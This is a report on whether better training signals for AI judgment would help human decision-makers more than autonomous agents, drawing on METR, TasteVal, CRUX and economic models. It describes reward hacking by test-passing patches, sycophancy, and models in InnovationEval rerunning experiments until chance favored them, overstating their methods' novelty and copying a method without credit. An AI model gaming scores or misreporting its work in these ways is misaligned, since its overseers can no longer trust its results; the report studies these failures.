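# Would better training signals for AI judgment favor human augmentation or autonomous agents?

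## Training signals, judgment and their two uses

A training signal is information about how good an AI model's output is, used to train the model. It may be a numerical reward, a label from a human annotator, or a preference for one answer over another. Since about 2024, language models have improved fastest where a machine can produce this signal automatically, especially in programming and mathematics. They have improved more slowly at judgment, which includes forecasting, giving advice, and weighing options and arguments. Many researchers want better training signals for judgment, but they disagree about what those signals would do. A model with better judgment could give people better advice before they decide. It could also make better decisions itself, with no person involved.

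### How a reward shapes a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of existing writing. The model computes a probability for each word that might come next, and it writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to one problem, each answer receives a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights so that highly rewarded answers become more probable.

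Suppose the problem is a bug in a program. The model writes sixteen patches, which are small changes to the code, and a computer runs the project's tests on each of them in a few seconds. Four patches pass and earn a reward of 1. The other twelve earn 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common version of the method the procedure subtracts this average, which leaves +0.75 for each passing patch and −0.25 for each failing one, and then shifts the weights in proportion. In symbols, the shift follows the average over all sixteen answers of

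(r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where x is the problem, y an answer, π(y | x) the probability that the model gives to that answer, r its reward and b the average reward. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the answer more probable. The formula contains no term for why a patch passed. Over millions of attempts the shifts add up to real skill, and occasionally to tricks that satisfy the tests and leave the bug in place.

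This kind of reward is verifiable, meaning that an automatic check computes it from a result such as a passed test, a valid proof or the outcome of an event.

Suppose a company's board asks whether to buy a competitor. The model can write sixteen memos as easily as sixteen patches, but there are no tests to run them against. The board will act on one memo at most. The result takes years to appear and also depends on interest rates, managers and luck. If the board declines the deal, nobody learns how the merger would have gone. Even a merger that fails may have been the right decision given what the board knew at the time.

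Developers usually use human preference as a substitute. People read two answers and pick the better one, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. In the standard formula, the probability that a reader prefers memo A to memo B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the reward model's scores for the two memos. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that the reader picks A is about 73%. Once the scores fit the recorded choices well, the reward model replaces the tests and can rate as many memos as training requires. It is a type of trained judge, a model that scores outputs.

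The great advantage of preferences is that they are available for almost any task. But the reader states a preference years before the merger succeeds or fails, so training rewards memos that look good to that reader at the time. A fluent memo that agrees with the chairman may be preferred to a correct one. This fault is commonly called sycophancy. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, note that it can leave a more capable model with worse judgment if its developers trained it harder to please users.

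### Advice for people and action by agents

In the rest of this report, judgment means skill at forecasting, weighing options and assessing arguments when there is no quick way to check the answer. The merger memo requires a great deal of judgment. The code patch requires less, but it still requires some because tests do not show whether a change is worth making.

An AI system can use this skill in two ways. A judgment-support tool informs a decision that a person then makes. For example, a model might write a memo about an acquisition before the board votes on it. An autonomous agent chooses and carries out actions over many steps without a person deciding each one. Given authority over the acquisition, an agent would pick the target, instruct the lawyers and make the offer. The same trained model can be used in both systems, which makes it hard to tell which use better training signals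 would favor.

Each use has its own measure. Human uplift is how much giving people the tool changes the quality of their decisions. Solo performance is how well the AI system does the task when no person takes part.

Uplift is the harder of the two to measure, because it requires human participants, including a comparison group. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a small trial. Two METR researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. (The program fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model a little further.) People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the point that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both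 groups had an AI model, so the figure compares the two models and doesn't measure how much either adds to unaided work. The task was also one that could be scored by timing the program, whereas a similar trial on mergers would need boards willing to accept random assignment, and then several years of waiting for results.

### Three senses of "favor"

Whether a training signal "favors" people depends on the comparison. A hypothetical set of 100 merger decisions, scored by how many come out right, can illustrate this.

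| | People alone | People with the tool | Human uplift | Solo performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Later, without the new signal | 60 | 66 | 6 | 74 |
| Later, with the new signal | 60 | 72 | 12 | 75 |

In the absolute sense, a signal favors people if it increases their uplift, whatever happens to agents. Here uplift rises from 4 to 12, so the signal favors people in this sense.

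The relative sense compares the gain in uplift with the gain in agents' solo performance over the same period. Uplift has risen by 8 and solo performance by 13, so the signal does not favor augmentation in this sense.

In the counterfactual sense, a training signal favors augmentation if it produces a larger gain in uplift than would have come without it. In the example, most of the improvement in solo performance would have come without the new signal, because models were already improving. The signal adds 6 points of uplift (12 with it, 6 without) but only 1 point of solo performance (75 with it, 74 without). It therefore favors augmentation in this sense, even though agents still pull ahead.

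Few people in the debate deny the absolute gain. A model that gives better advice will help at least some of those who take it. The dispute is over the relative and the counterfactual gain, and the two belong together in what is called a differential effect: a larger gain in human uplift than in solo performance, compared with what would have happened anyway. If U and S stand for uplift and solo performance, with 1 for the world that has the signal and 0 for the world that lacks it, the effect is

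D = (U₁ − U₀) − (S₁ − S₀)

and the signal favors people when D is above zero. In the table D is 6 − 1 = 5. Nobody observes both worlds, so every estimate of D rests on some guess about the missing one.

### The gap in judgment at the end of 2026

This matters largely because models do not yet judge as well as they code, although there is much less evidence on judgment than on code.

The best-known measure of progress on checkable work is METR's time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each AI agent's results to estimate how the agent's chance of success changes with the time a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. It measures how difficult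 a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent takes, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR designs the tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a machine can check, which makes them much more like the patch than the merger.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 20 update, estimates that these horizons double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty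 in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of METR's analysis. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the ordinary variation between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The same update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

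METR probably took the second task from Cooper and colleagues' dataset, which it had already used in September to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). The dataset covers what Cooper and colleagues call conceptual questions, which have no accessible true answer and no agreed method of finding one, but on which argument can still make progress. For example, nobody can check whether utilitarianism is correct, but people can agree to some extent on whether a given objection to it is relevant, central or confused. Cooper and colleagues therefore collected 951 critiques of written positions and had experts rate each one for strength, correctness, clarity and several other qualities.

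One position in the set is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts gave this almost nothing for strength, since a report of somebody's belief is a plain fact whatever the belief is about. A second critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true means endorsing whatever she thinks people ought to do. The experts gave this one nearly full marks. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9 out of 1 for strength and a perfect score for correctness. It reached its verdict quickly and in confident, well-organised prose, the kind of output a preference reward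 can easily encourage.

The standard here is agreement with a few people. Emery Cooper alone supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and the team acknowledges that some subjectivity remains. If a model scores below humans on such a test, its judgments match those of careful raters less closely than other people's do, but that doesn't establish that the model is wrong. For something like the merger memo, there is usually no firmer standard.

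Models are improving at judgment too. According to Newsroom America, METR rates recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Nobody yet knows how fast they are improving. Faisal reports METR's own caveats that it has few judgment tasks and that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Matt Putz of METR adds that such tasks are inherently harder to study and even harder to quantify. Judgment is hard to measure for the same reason it is hard to train, which is that there is no quick way to check it.

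Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found a recent acceleration in progress on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR found that even in software, agents score substantially lower when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of relying on an algorithm.

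OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees assign than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite. The author and investor Ramez Naam tried to estimate this gap from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Faisal reports Naam's calculation that real-world horizons at an 80% success rate are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while extrapolation from METR's chart gives figures 41 and 33 times higher. Those ratios don't measure judgment alone, because an employee's task also depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the company's code, which METR deliberately leaves out of its tasks.

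*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) makes the strongest claim about the gap, describing a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The three researchers still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their own evidence comes from CRUX, a project that gives agents long, messy assignments, including open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. This result is better evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing. Showing growth would require a rate of progress for open-ended work to compare with the 3.6-month figure for checkable work, and METR has too few judgment tasks to provide one.

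### Three positions

Suppose, then, that someone found a training signal that did for the merger memo what tests have done for the patch.

One camp expects better training signals to benefit mainly people, because judgment is what human decision-makers most need from a tool. It sees work on these signals as a way to develop helpful AI capabilities sooner than others.

Others expect autonomous agents to gain at least as much, because the skill needed to write a sound memo is also useful to a system that acts on the memo on its own.

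A smaller group accepts that agents would benefit and welcomes this, arguing that agents will act in the world anyway and should do so with good judgment.

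## The case that people would gain most

Much of the reasoning for this view comes from *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay by Lukas Finnveden published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. ("Epistemics" means the ways in which people work out what is true.) Finnveden says that the vast majority of powerful people want neither human extinction nor an AI takeover, so most of the risk of these outcomes comes from "unforced errors". He would more than halve his own estimate of the probability of takeover if people held reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk. This is a personal guess, but it shows why this camp values advice so highly: it thinks decision-makers already want to avoid disaster but lack an accurate picture of their situation.

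In another article, Forethought describes advice tools that could give decision-makers automated briefings before high-stakes decisions and forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters, and could let anyone look up how often a public figure had been right. Forethought expects both early gains and early losses to compound, because the better people's tools and information are, the easier they find it to recognise what would improve their reasoning further.

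### Understanding and building

Finnveden distinguishes using AI to understand and predict the world, as in forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, from using it to build new technologies, as in coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. He suspects, without being confident, that it would be good for understanding to advance faster than building, since new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands, and better understanding could reduce both dangers. This idea is useful only if someone can speed up understanding without speeding up building just as much, and he gives four reasons to think that is possible.

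- **Feedback loops.** Building usually has better ones, which is the main difference between the code patch and the merger memo.
- **Precise models.** An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge before anyone pours concrete. No equation of similar accuracy predicts whether the staff of two merged companies will work well together.
- **Modularity.** Technical work divides into specialised parts, so a programmer can fix one file while knowing little about the rest of the system. The memo has to combine accounts, competition law, personalities and the state of the market.
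- **Political bias.** Hardly anyone has a political stake in a bug fix. Questions of policy and strategy attract people who want a particular answer, and a good analyst has to correct for that.

The first two matter most to Finnveden because they change how people work. A developer with fast tests can produce many ideas and keep whatever works, but without such tests the reasoning itself has to be good enough to trust. A training signal that taught models to weigh messy, politically loaded evidence would therefore help a lot with the memo and less with the patch, which already has tests.

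He concedes that all four have exceptions. A forecast about next week gets feedback quickly, while it can take a decade to show that a new drug works. AI research is especially hard to classify. Finnveden lists it under building, but METR's judgment tasks included designing new AI evaluations, a part of AI research where models were still weak. A training signal that improved judgment would probably speed up that work too.

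The distinction also separates kinds of work, but the dispute here is about who benefits. An agent in charge of an acquisition needs to understand the world as much as a board does, and Finnveden wants good judgment behind important decisions whether people or AI systems make them. His four reasons support the claim that judgment can advance separately from engineering, but they do not show that people would gain most from the advance. His essay also contains a good argument for that second claim.

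### Knowledge that stays inside the model

Suppose a company trains an AI system to predict the stock market. The system could develop powerful methods of reasoning and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developers would see only a list of projected prices. An automated trading agent needs only that list, while a finance minister who wonders whether a bank is about to fail would want to know the hypothesis behind the bank's projected price. Training never rewarded the system for being able to explain that hypothesis.

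An AI system can already use its knowledge when it works alone, but that knowledge contributes much less to human uplift until someone draws it out. Work on drawing it out could therefore raise uplift while leaving solo performance roughly unchanged, as a differential effect requires. Finnveden warns that without this work, people may be able to use the full abilities of AI only for goals that are easy to measure. For instance, it is easier to measure whether a model has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true.

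Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains it with two imaginary models. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. Both give the same answer and get the same reward when the judge is right, but the simulator gets more reward when the judge is mistaken. Ordinary preference training therefore pushes toward the simulator in the cases where a person most needs help.

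There is some evidence that models have knowledge they do not express. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews experiments in which linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model, recovered correct answers even though the model's written answers were wrong. The experimenters could tell that the probes had worked because they knew the correct answers. Nobody knows the correct answer about the merger, so it would be hard to tell whether a probe had found the model's real assessment or something else.

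A medical study resembles the stock market example. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers examined Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The nine internal features behind most of its performance all tracked the length of the fragments, which earlier research had not tied to the disease. The researchers had expected the model to rely mainly on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA. They then built a simple formula from 11 measurements of fragment length and tried it on 25 people from a separate study. When given one patient and one healthy person at random, the formula ranked the patient higher 78% of the time, compared with 55% for a formula based on methylation and 50% for guessing. The group was so small that the true figure for fragment length could plausibly be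 anywhere from 56% to 95%, and Goodfire acknowledges that length might reflect how the laboratories collected samples rather than the disease. But other scientists can now test whether fragment length is a sign of Alzheimer's, which they could not have done if the model had given only a diagnosis.

People also have to be able to learn what researchers extract. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for concepts behind its plans, kept those that were new compared with human games and that another AI system could learn, and turned them into puzzles. Four leading grandmasters tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles, on which all four did better. On one concept, a grandmaster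 found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles before the lesson and in two of four after it. On another, which involved valuing space above captured pieces, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move before the lesson and missed it afterwards.

With so few players and puzzles, luck may explain part of the improvement, and the score measured agreement with AlphaZero, not games won. But any gain went to the people, because AlphaZero played no better at the end of the study than at the start. The study therefore supports the case in the counterfactual sense. AlphaZero remained much stronger than the players, though, so the study doesn't show that people can close the gap with machines.

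### Two filters for lasting work

A project can help people now and be irrelevant in three years. Finnveden proposes two filters to avoid this. The first is that the work should become more useful as computing power grows. This comes from what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, that methods built on human knowledge tend to do worse than methods that use more computation. For example, a team might spend a year writing rules for how a model should look up base rates (how often similar events have happened), only for the next model to do better without any rules.

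The second filter excludes whatever industry is about to do anyway. AI companies already have huge incentives to build agents that can handle longer tasks and to learn how to train on synthetic data, which AI systems produce. A small group that works on the same things with less money changes very little. In the counterfactual comparison, if a company would have developed a training signal anyway, U₁ equals U₀, S₁ equals S₀ and D is zero, however useful the signal is.

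One project that Finnveden thinks passes both filters is generating forecasting questions automatically. Some AI systems would write questions about the next day's newspaper, others would answer them, and a third group would read the paper and grade the answers. Researchers have since trained models on forecasts. For events one to twelve months away, Finnveden expects too little data to train pure intuition, but enough to learn which kinds of reasoning tend to work. For events more than a year away, there would be no outcomes to train on, so people would have to give the feedback, guided by what they had learned from the shorter-term forecasts. He therefore wants those lessons in a form that people can read, such as a finding about how reliable arguments from analogy tend to be.

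Another is to run experiments on which arguments and which kinds of conversation with AI lead people toward the truth. In some experiments, people and AI systems would work together to forecast as well as possible. In others, a team would make the AI as subtly misleading as it could and see whether people noticed. These experiments are more urgent than they look because human volunteers already know what happened over the last ten years, so developers can't test them on forecasting it. Developers can test a model on the past by training it only on old documents, although reliably dating documents has proved surprisingly difficult.

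These two projects would help different parties. Automatic questions make excellent use of computation, but they produce a model that forecasts well by itself, which an agent can use as easily as a person can. Experiments with human readers are slow and expensive, and their results mainly help systems that have a human reader. But data on what changes people's minds would also help an agent that needed to persuade someone, and Finnveden expects the work to favor true beliefs only if developers take care to reward truth over persuasion.

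### The bottlenecks in 2026

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a 2026 update, considers how this changes once AI systems do much of the research and development. Two years earlier, the main obstacle to good judgment-support tools was the quality of the underlying models. By 2026, many useful tools could probably run on existing models, and the bigger obstacle was that few people had seriously tried to build them. As AI takes over that work, Forethought expects the main bottlenecks to become ground truth, adoption and compute.

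Ground truth means a way to tell whether a tool's answers are good. Forethought thinks most tools can become fairly useful without it by relying on the underlying model's general good sense, but that its absence becomes a problem when developers try to make them excellent. Human judgment can substitute for ground truth, but it becomes disproportionately expensive as machines do more of the surrounding work.

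Forethought sees no severe problem with ground truth in forecasting and thinks investors are probably already interested. That makes forecasting a weaker candidate by Finnveden's second filter than it was in 2024. Forethought worries most about conceptual research, because people are bad at telling, in the moment, whether an explanation has clarified something or merely feels satisfying. Rewarding the explanations people prefer might lead to what Forethought calls epistemic misalignment, in which powerful tools steer people away from the truth and nobody can detect it.

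A commenter on *AI for AI for Epistemics* points out that technical progress and this kind of understanding have often gone together, as in England, which produced both analytic philosophy and the Industrial Revolution. The commenter doubts that this will continue, because philosophy may have made a one-time contribution to technology through logic and the philosophy of science, and because the abilities of AI systems are already more uneven than those of people. If the pattern does end, technology will by default advance faster than understanding, and deliberate work on training signals for judgment could make a large difference.

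Slow adoption counts against the case that people would gain most. An agent benefits from better judgment as soon as its developer installs the new model. A board first has to hear about the tool, learn how far to trust it and change how it makes decisions. Meanwhile, agents' solo performance can keep rising while the uplift to people stays flat. People may also settle on the wrong tool. Forethought warns of "trust lock-in", where a mediocre early product wins users, recommends itself to them and keeps better products out.

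Compute has a similar effect, since the actors with the largest computing budgets will be best placed to build strong tools, and many of them are also building agents. Forethought advises persuading these actors that the tools are worth the money. It also advises starting now on work that takes human time, such as collecting many people's views on what wise decisions look like or recording researchers' internal discussions. Abundant AI labor may not speed up such work later.

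### Why better tools might protect human judgment

All this assumes that people will keep making the decisions. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) offers an economic reason to expect that they will.

The three economists consider a person who improves a piece of work in rounds, such as a designer revising a product. In each round the designer notices a possible improvement with probability g, which they call opportunity judgment. The designer then carries it out and gains M, the value of the improvement minus the cost of the effort. If the designer notices nothing, the work ends. Let V be the expected value of the whole process. With probability g the designer gains M and is then back in the starting position, so

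V = g(M + V)

which gives

V = gM / (1 − g)

The average number of improvements is g / (1 − g), which is 4 when g is 0.8 and 9 when g is 0.9. Suppose a design program makes each improvement easier and so adds 1 to M. It adds 4 to the value of the work of the designer with a g of 0.8, and 9 for the designer with a g of 0.9. A modest difference in judgment therefore more than doubles the benefit of the same tool. Greater skill in carrying out the improvements reduces this benefit, because the program replaces some of that skill.

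The economists also describe payoff judgment, which is knowing what to do with a result. A doctor gains little from an accurate AI diagnosis if she cannot identify a treatment. Better tools do not always make this kind of judgment more valuable, since people put in less effort when they have a tool and may succeed less often. Little evidence separates the two kinds of judgment from practical skill. Agrawal and colleagues cite one randomized study of a university debating competition, in which an AI tool made weaker debaters clearer and helped stronger ones with credibility, refutation and the quality of their arguments.

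In their account, full automation requires someone to set the judgment in advance, in rules or training data, so an automated system adapts less well to individual cases. They represent this loss by a number ρ (rho) between 0 and 1. If a designer notices an improvement with probability g, the machine detects it with probability ρg. When g and ρ are both 0.9, the machine's probability is 0.81. The designer makes 9 improvements on average, and the machine makes 0.81 / 0.19, or about 4.3. A 10% loss of judgment reduces the number of improvements by more than half. To break even, the machine must gain about 2.1 times as much from each improvement, by working more cheaply or succeeding more often.

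If the designer gets a better tool that raises M from 1 to 2, the value of the designer's work rises from 9 to 18. The machine must then gain about 4.2 from each improvement, twice as much as before. Better tools for people make it harder for full automation to beat a person who uses them, which Agrawal and colleagues call the paradox of tool improvement. As historical support, they note that banks employed more people in branches after cash machines arrived, and that AT&T took nearly 100 years to automate telephone switching completely.

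Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) quotes economists who reach a similar conclusion for another reason. They accept that AI will replace experts in some cases, but expect that in many more it will be better at working with people than at automating their work, because a system that does not follow fixed rules is harder to trust on its own. This argument depends on current models being unreliable, which developers are working to change.

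### When the machine's own judgment improves

The paradox depends on the assumption that a better tool helps only the person. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, the tool raises the person's M and leaves the automated system with the same ρ, the same costs and the same rate of success. The person still supplies the judgment. This assumption is reasonable for a drawing program, but a training signal for judgment would improve the machine's judgment, which is where it is supposed to fall short.

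If training raised ρ from 0.9 to 0.99, the machine in the example would make 8.2 improvements to the designer's 9, and would need only a 10% advantage on each. The economists note that automation wins more easily as ρ approaches 1. Their definition caps ρ at 1, so the model can't represent a machine with better judgment than the person. At a probability of 0.95, such a machine would make 19 improvements.

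Defenders of the optimistic view reply that the same signal could also raise the person's g, because a tool with good judgment can point out opportunities that its user would have missed. The economists keep g constant for simplicity and mention in a footnote that a tool might increase it. Suppose M is 1 and the new signal raises the designer's g from 0.80 to 0.85. The value of the designer's work rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 1.7. If the signal also raises the machine's own probability from 0.72 to 0.84, the value of the machine's work rises from 2.6 to about 5.3, a gain of 2.7. D is then about −1, and the signal favors agents. If the signal raises the machine's probability only to 0.75, the gain is only 0.4, D is about +1.2, and the signal favors people. Since the formula allows either result, the case for people depends on finding signals that help mostly through a human reader.

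## The case that autonomous agents would gain as much or more

People who expect agents to gain at least as much doubt that such signals will be easy to find. An adviser and an agent usually run on the same trained model, so improving the judgment of one also improves the other's. Agents may need better judgment more, because they already carry out plans well but often choose poor ones. An agent that acts without waiting for a person is also faster and cheaper. If developers can earn more from agents than from advisers, they have good reason to use any improvement in judgment for agents.

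### One model behind both uses

If a tool and an agent choose actions by the same calculation, anyone who improves it for the tool also improves it for the agent. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the two this way in an early account that the pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes and argues against in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool calculates which action would best achieve a goal and then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. He found this reassuring because programmers could build the calculation and leave out the action.

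The memo writer and the acquisition agent in the merger example can run on the same weights. They differ in their instructions, the software they can use and what the company allows them to do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something close to this while measuring how well models plan machine-learning experiments. It gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the same tasks in two arrangements, one where it only described experiments for a separate coding agent to run and one where it did everything itself. Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as human experts when it only planned and 0.80 times when it worked alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the coding agent was also Opus 4.8 and tried whatever the planner described, whereas a board of directors might not follow a memo's advice.

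A developer could keep the two uses apart by training a separate model for advice and never using it in an agent. Nothing technical prevents this, but the developer would have to maintain two models and sell an agent while knowing how to make it better.

Skill can also accumulate in tools before agents are ready to use it. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes language models that plan well as an "accelerant" for agents that arrive later. By late 2026 many agents already exist, so the skill can transfer to them with little delay.

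### Agents that execute well and choose badly

Better judgment is worth more to those who can act on it cheaply. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, raising judgment (g) from 0.80 to 0.85 is worth about 1.7 to a designer who gains 1 from each improvement (M = 1). The same rise is worth 5 to an agent whose lower costs bring M to 3.

The agents whose papers failed in the CRUX project were in roughly this position. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model usage. The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People helped only with logistics, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Researchers who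 wrote the original papers then graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with ideas much like the experts' but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for reasons that the human experts later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a verifier able to judge research reliably could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning, in which case a trained judge's assessments would serve as the agents' reward.

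*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research (2026)* also treats the quality of ideas as the bottleneck. It cites expert reviews in which language models' ideas often looked convincing but proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Some of the failures, such as ignoring the page limit, had little to do with judgment. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked judgment, lacked creativity, or became stuck on an early conclusion. A better reward for judgment would address only some of these problems.

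### What TasteVal measured

TasteVal separates choosing from executing much more cleanly. Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark fixes the problem and tests the other two skills. Its eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested may only describe experiments. The coding agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 (an Nvidia data-center chip) and reports the results. The tested model then plans the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. It sees a practice score for each attempt, but the final score comes from data it never sees.

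Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same coding agent and budgets. They had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each task, after four to sixteen paid hours of reading, and the best attempt became the standard. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

The main measure is compute efficiency. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a given score and the model reaches it in 10, the model has an efficiency of 2. By this measure, doubling a model's taste counts as much as running the same experiments in half the time.

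Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes the result. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had an efficiency of 0.03. The efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Results vary so much between tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure.

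Final scores show no such acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only final scores, ignoring how much chip time each model used, performance doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break. The two results are compatible because experiments bring diminishing returns. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of the final score after 20 hours and spends another 20 on the last tenth. A model that scores 11% higher at every point matches the expert's final score in half the time, so its efficiency is 2, but its final score is only 11% higher. The three-month figure therefore measures how quickly models reach a level that people can also reach, and is a much weaker measure of how far beyond it they go.

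The tasks also resemble the code patch more than the merger memo, since every attempt gets a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method from the models on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. Still, both models lost about half their efficiency, as one would expect if part of the measured taste were skill at following a score.

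People also kept some advantages. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best models, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

TasteVal supports the view that agents can gain a great deal from better judgment, but it doesn't show that they gain more than people do. Like the models, the experts wrote no code themselves. They had the same coding agent, so they also had the easy execution that makes judgment valuable. A person who can use an agent to carry out a plan also has a high M.

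### Inventing a method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval requires more than efficient search. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from a single task, inventing a technique for the later stage of training that beats a strong existing method. It compares the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO comes from a recent paper by human researchers that Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to produce the idea, implement it, analyse the results and try again.

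Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. That fell to 15% after Owen and Bye corrected for the method slowing training and excluded gains from outside the task's scope. Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, and both wrote reports that made their methods look newer and more useful than they were.

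This looks like a failure of judgment, but a further test shows that execution is still a bottleneck too on work of this kind, so agents need more than better choices. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of remembering it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it, and Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so knowing the right idea was not enough.

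The InnovationEval and TasteVal results are more compatible than they appear from the figures of 15% and 2.3. When Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions by originality, none contained a component new to the literature, and neither did the experts' submissions. Models can now outpace good researchers at combining and adjusting known methods when a score guides them, but creating a new method requires something else. However, InnovationEval is one task with two main contestants, and both predate Opus 5.5. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast.

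### Judgment that arrives anyway

Agents might not need a special training signal. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposes making AI systems better strategists so that they might help people pause dangerous research. Ben Goldhaber, a writer on AI advisers, replied that he expects strategic competence to "largely track general model capabilities". Another commenter expects it to improve regardless, because developers are already pushing their models in that direction.

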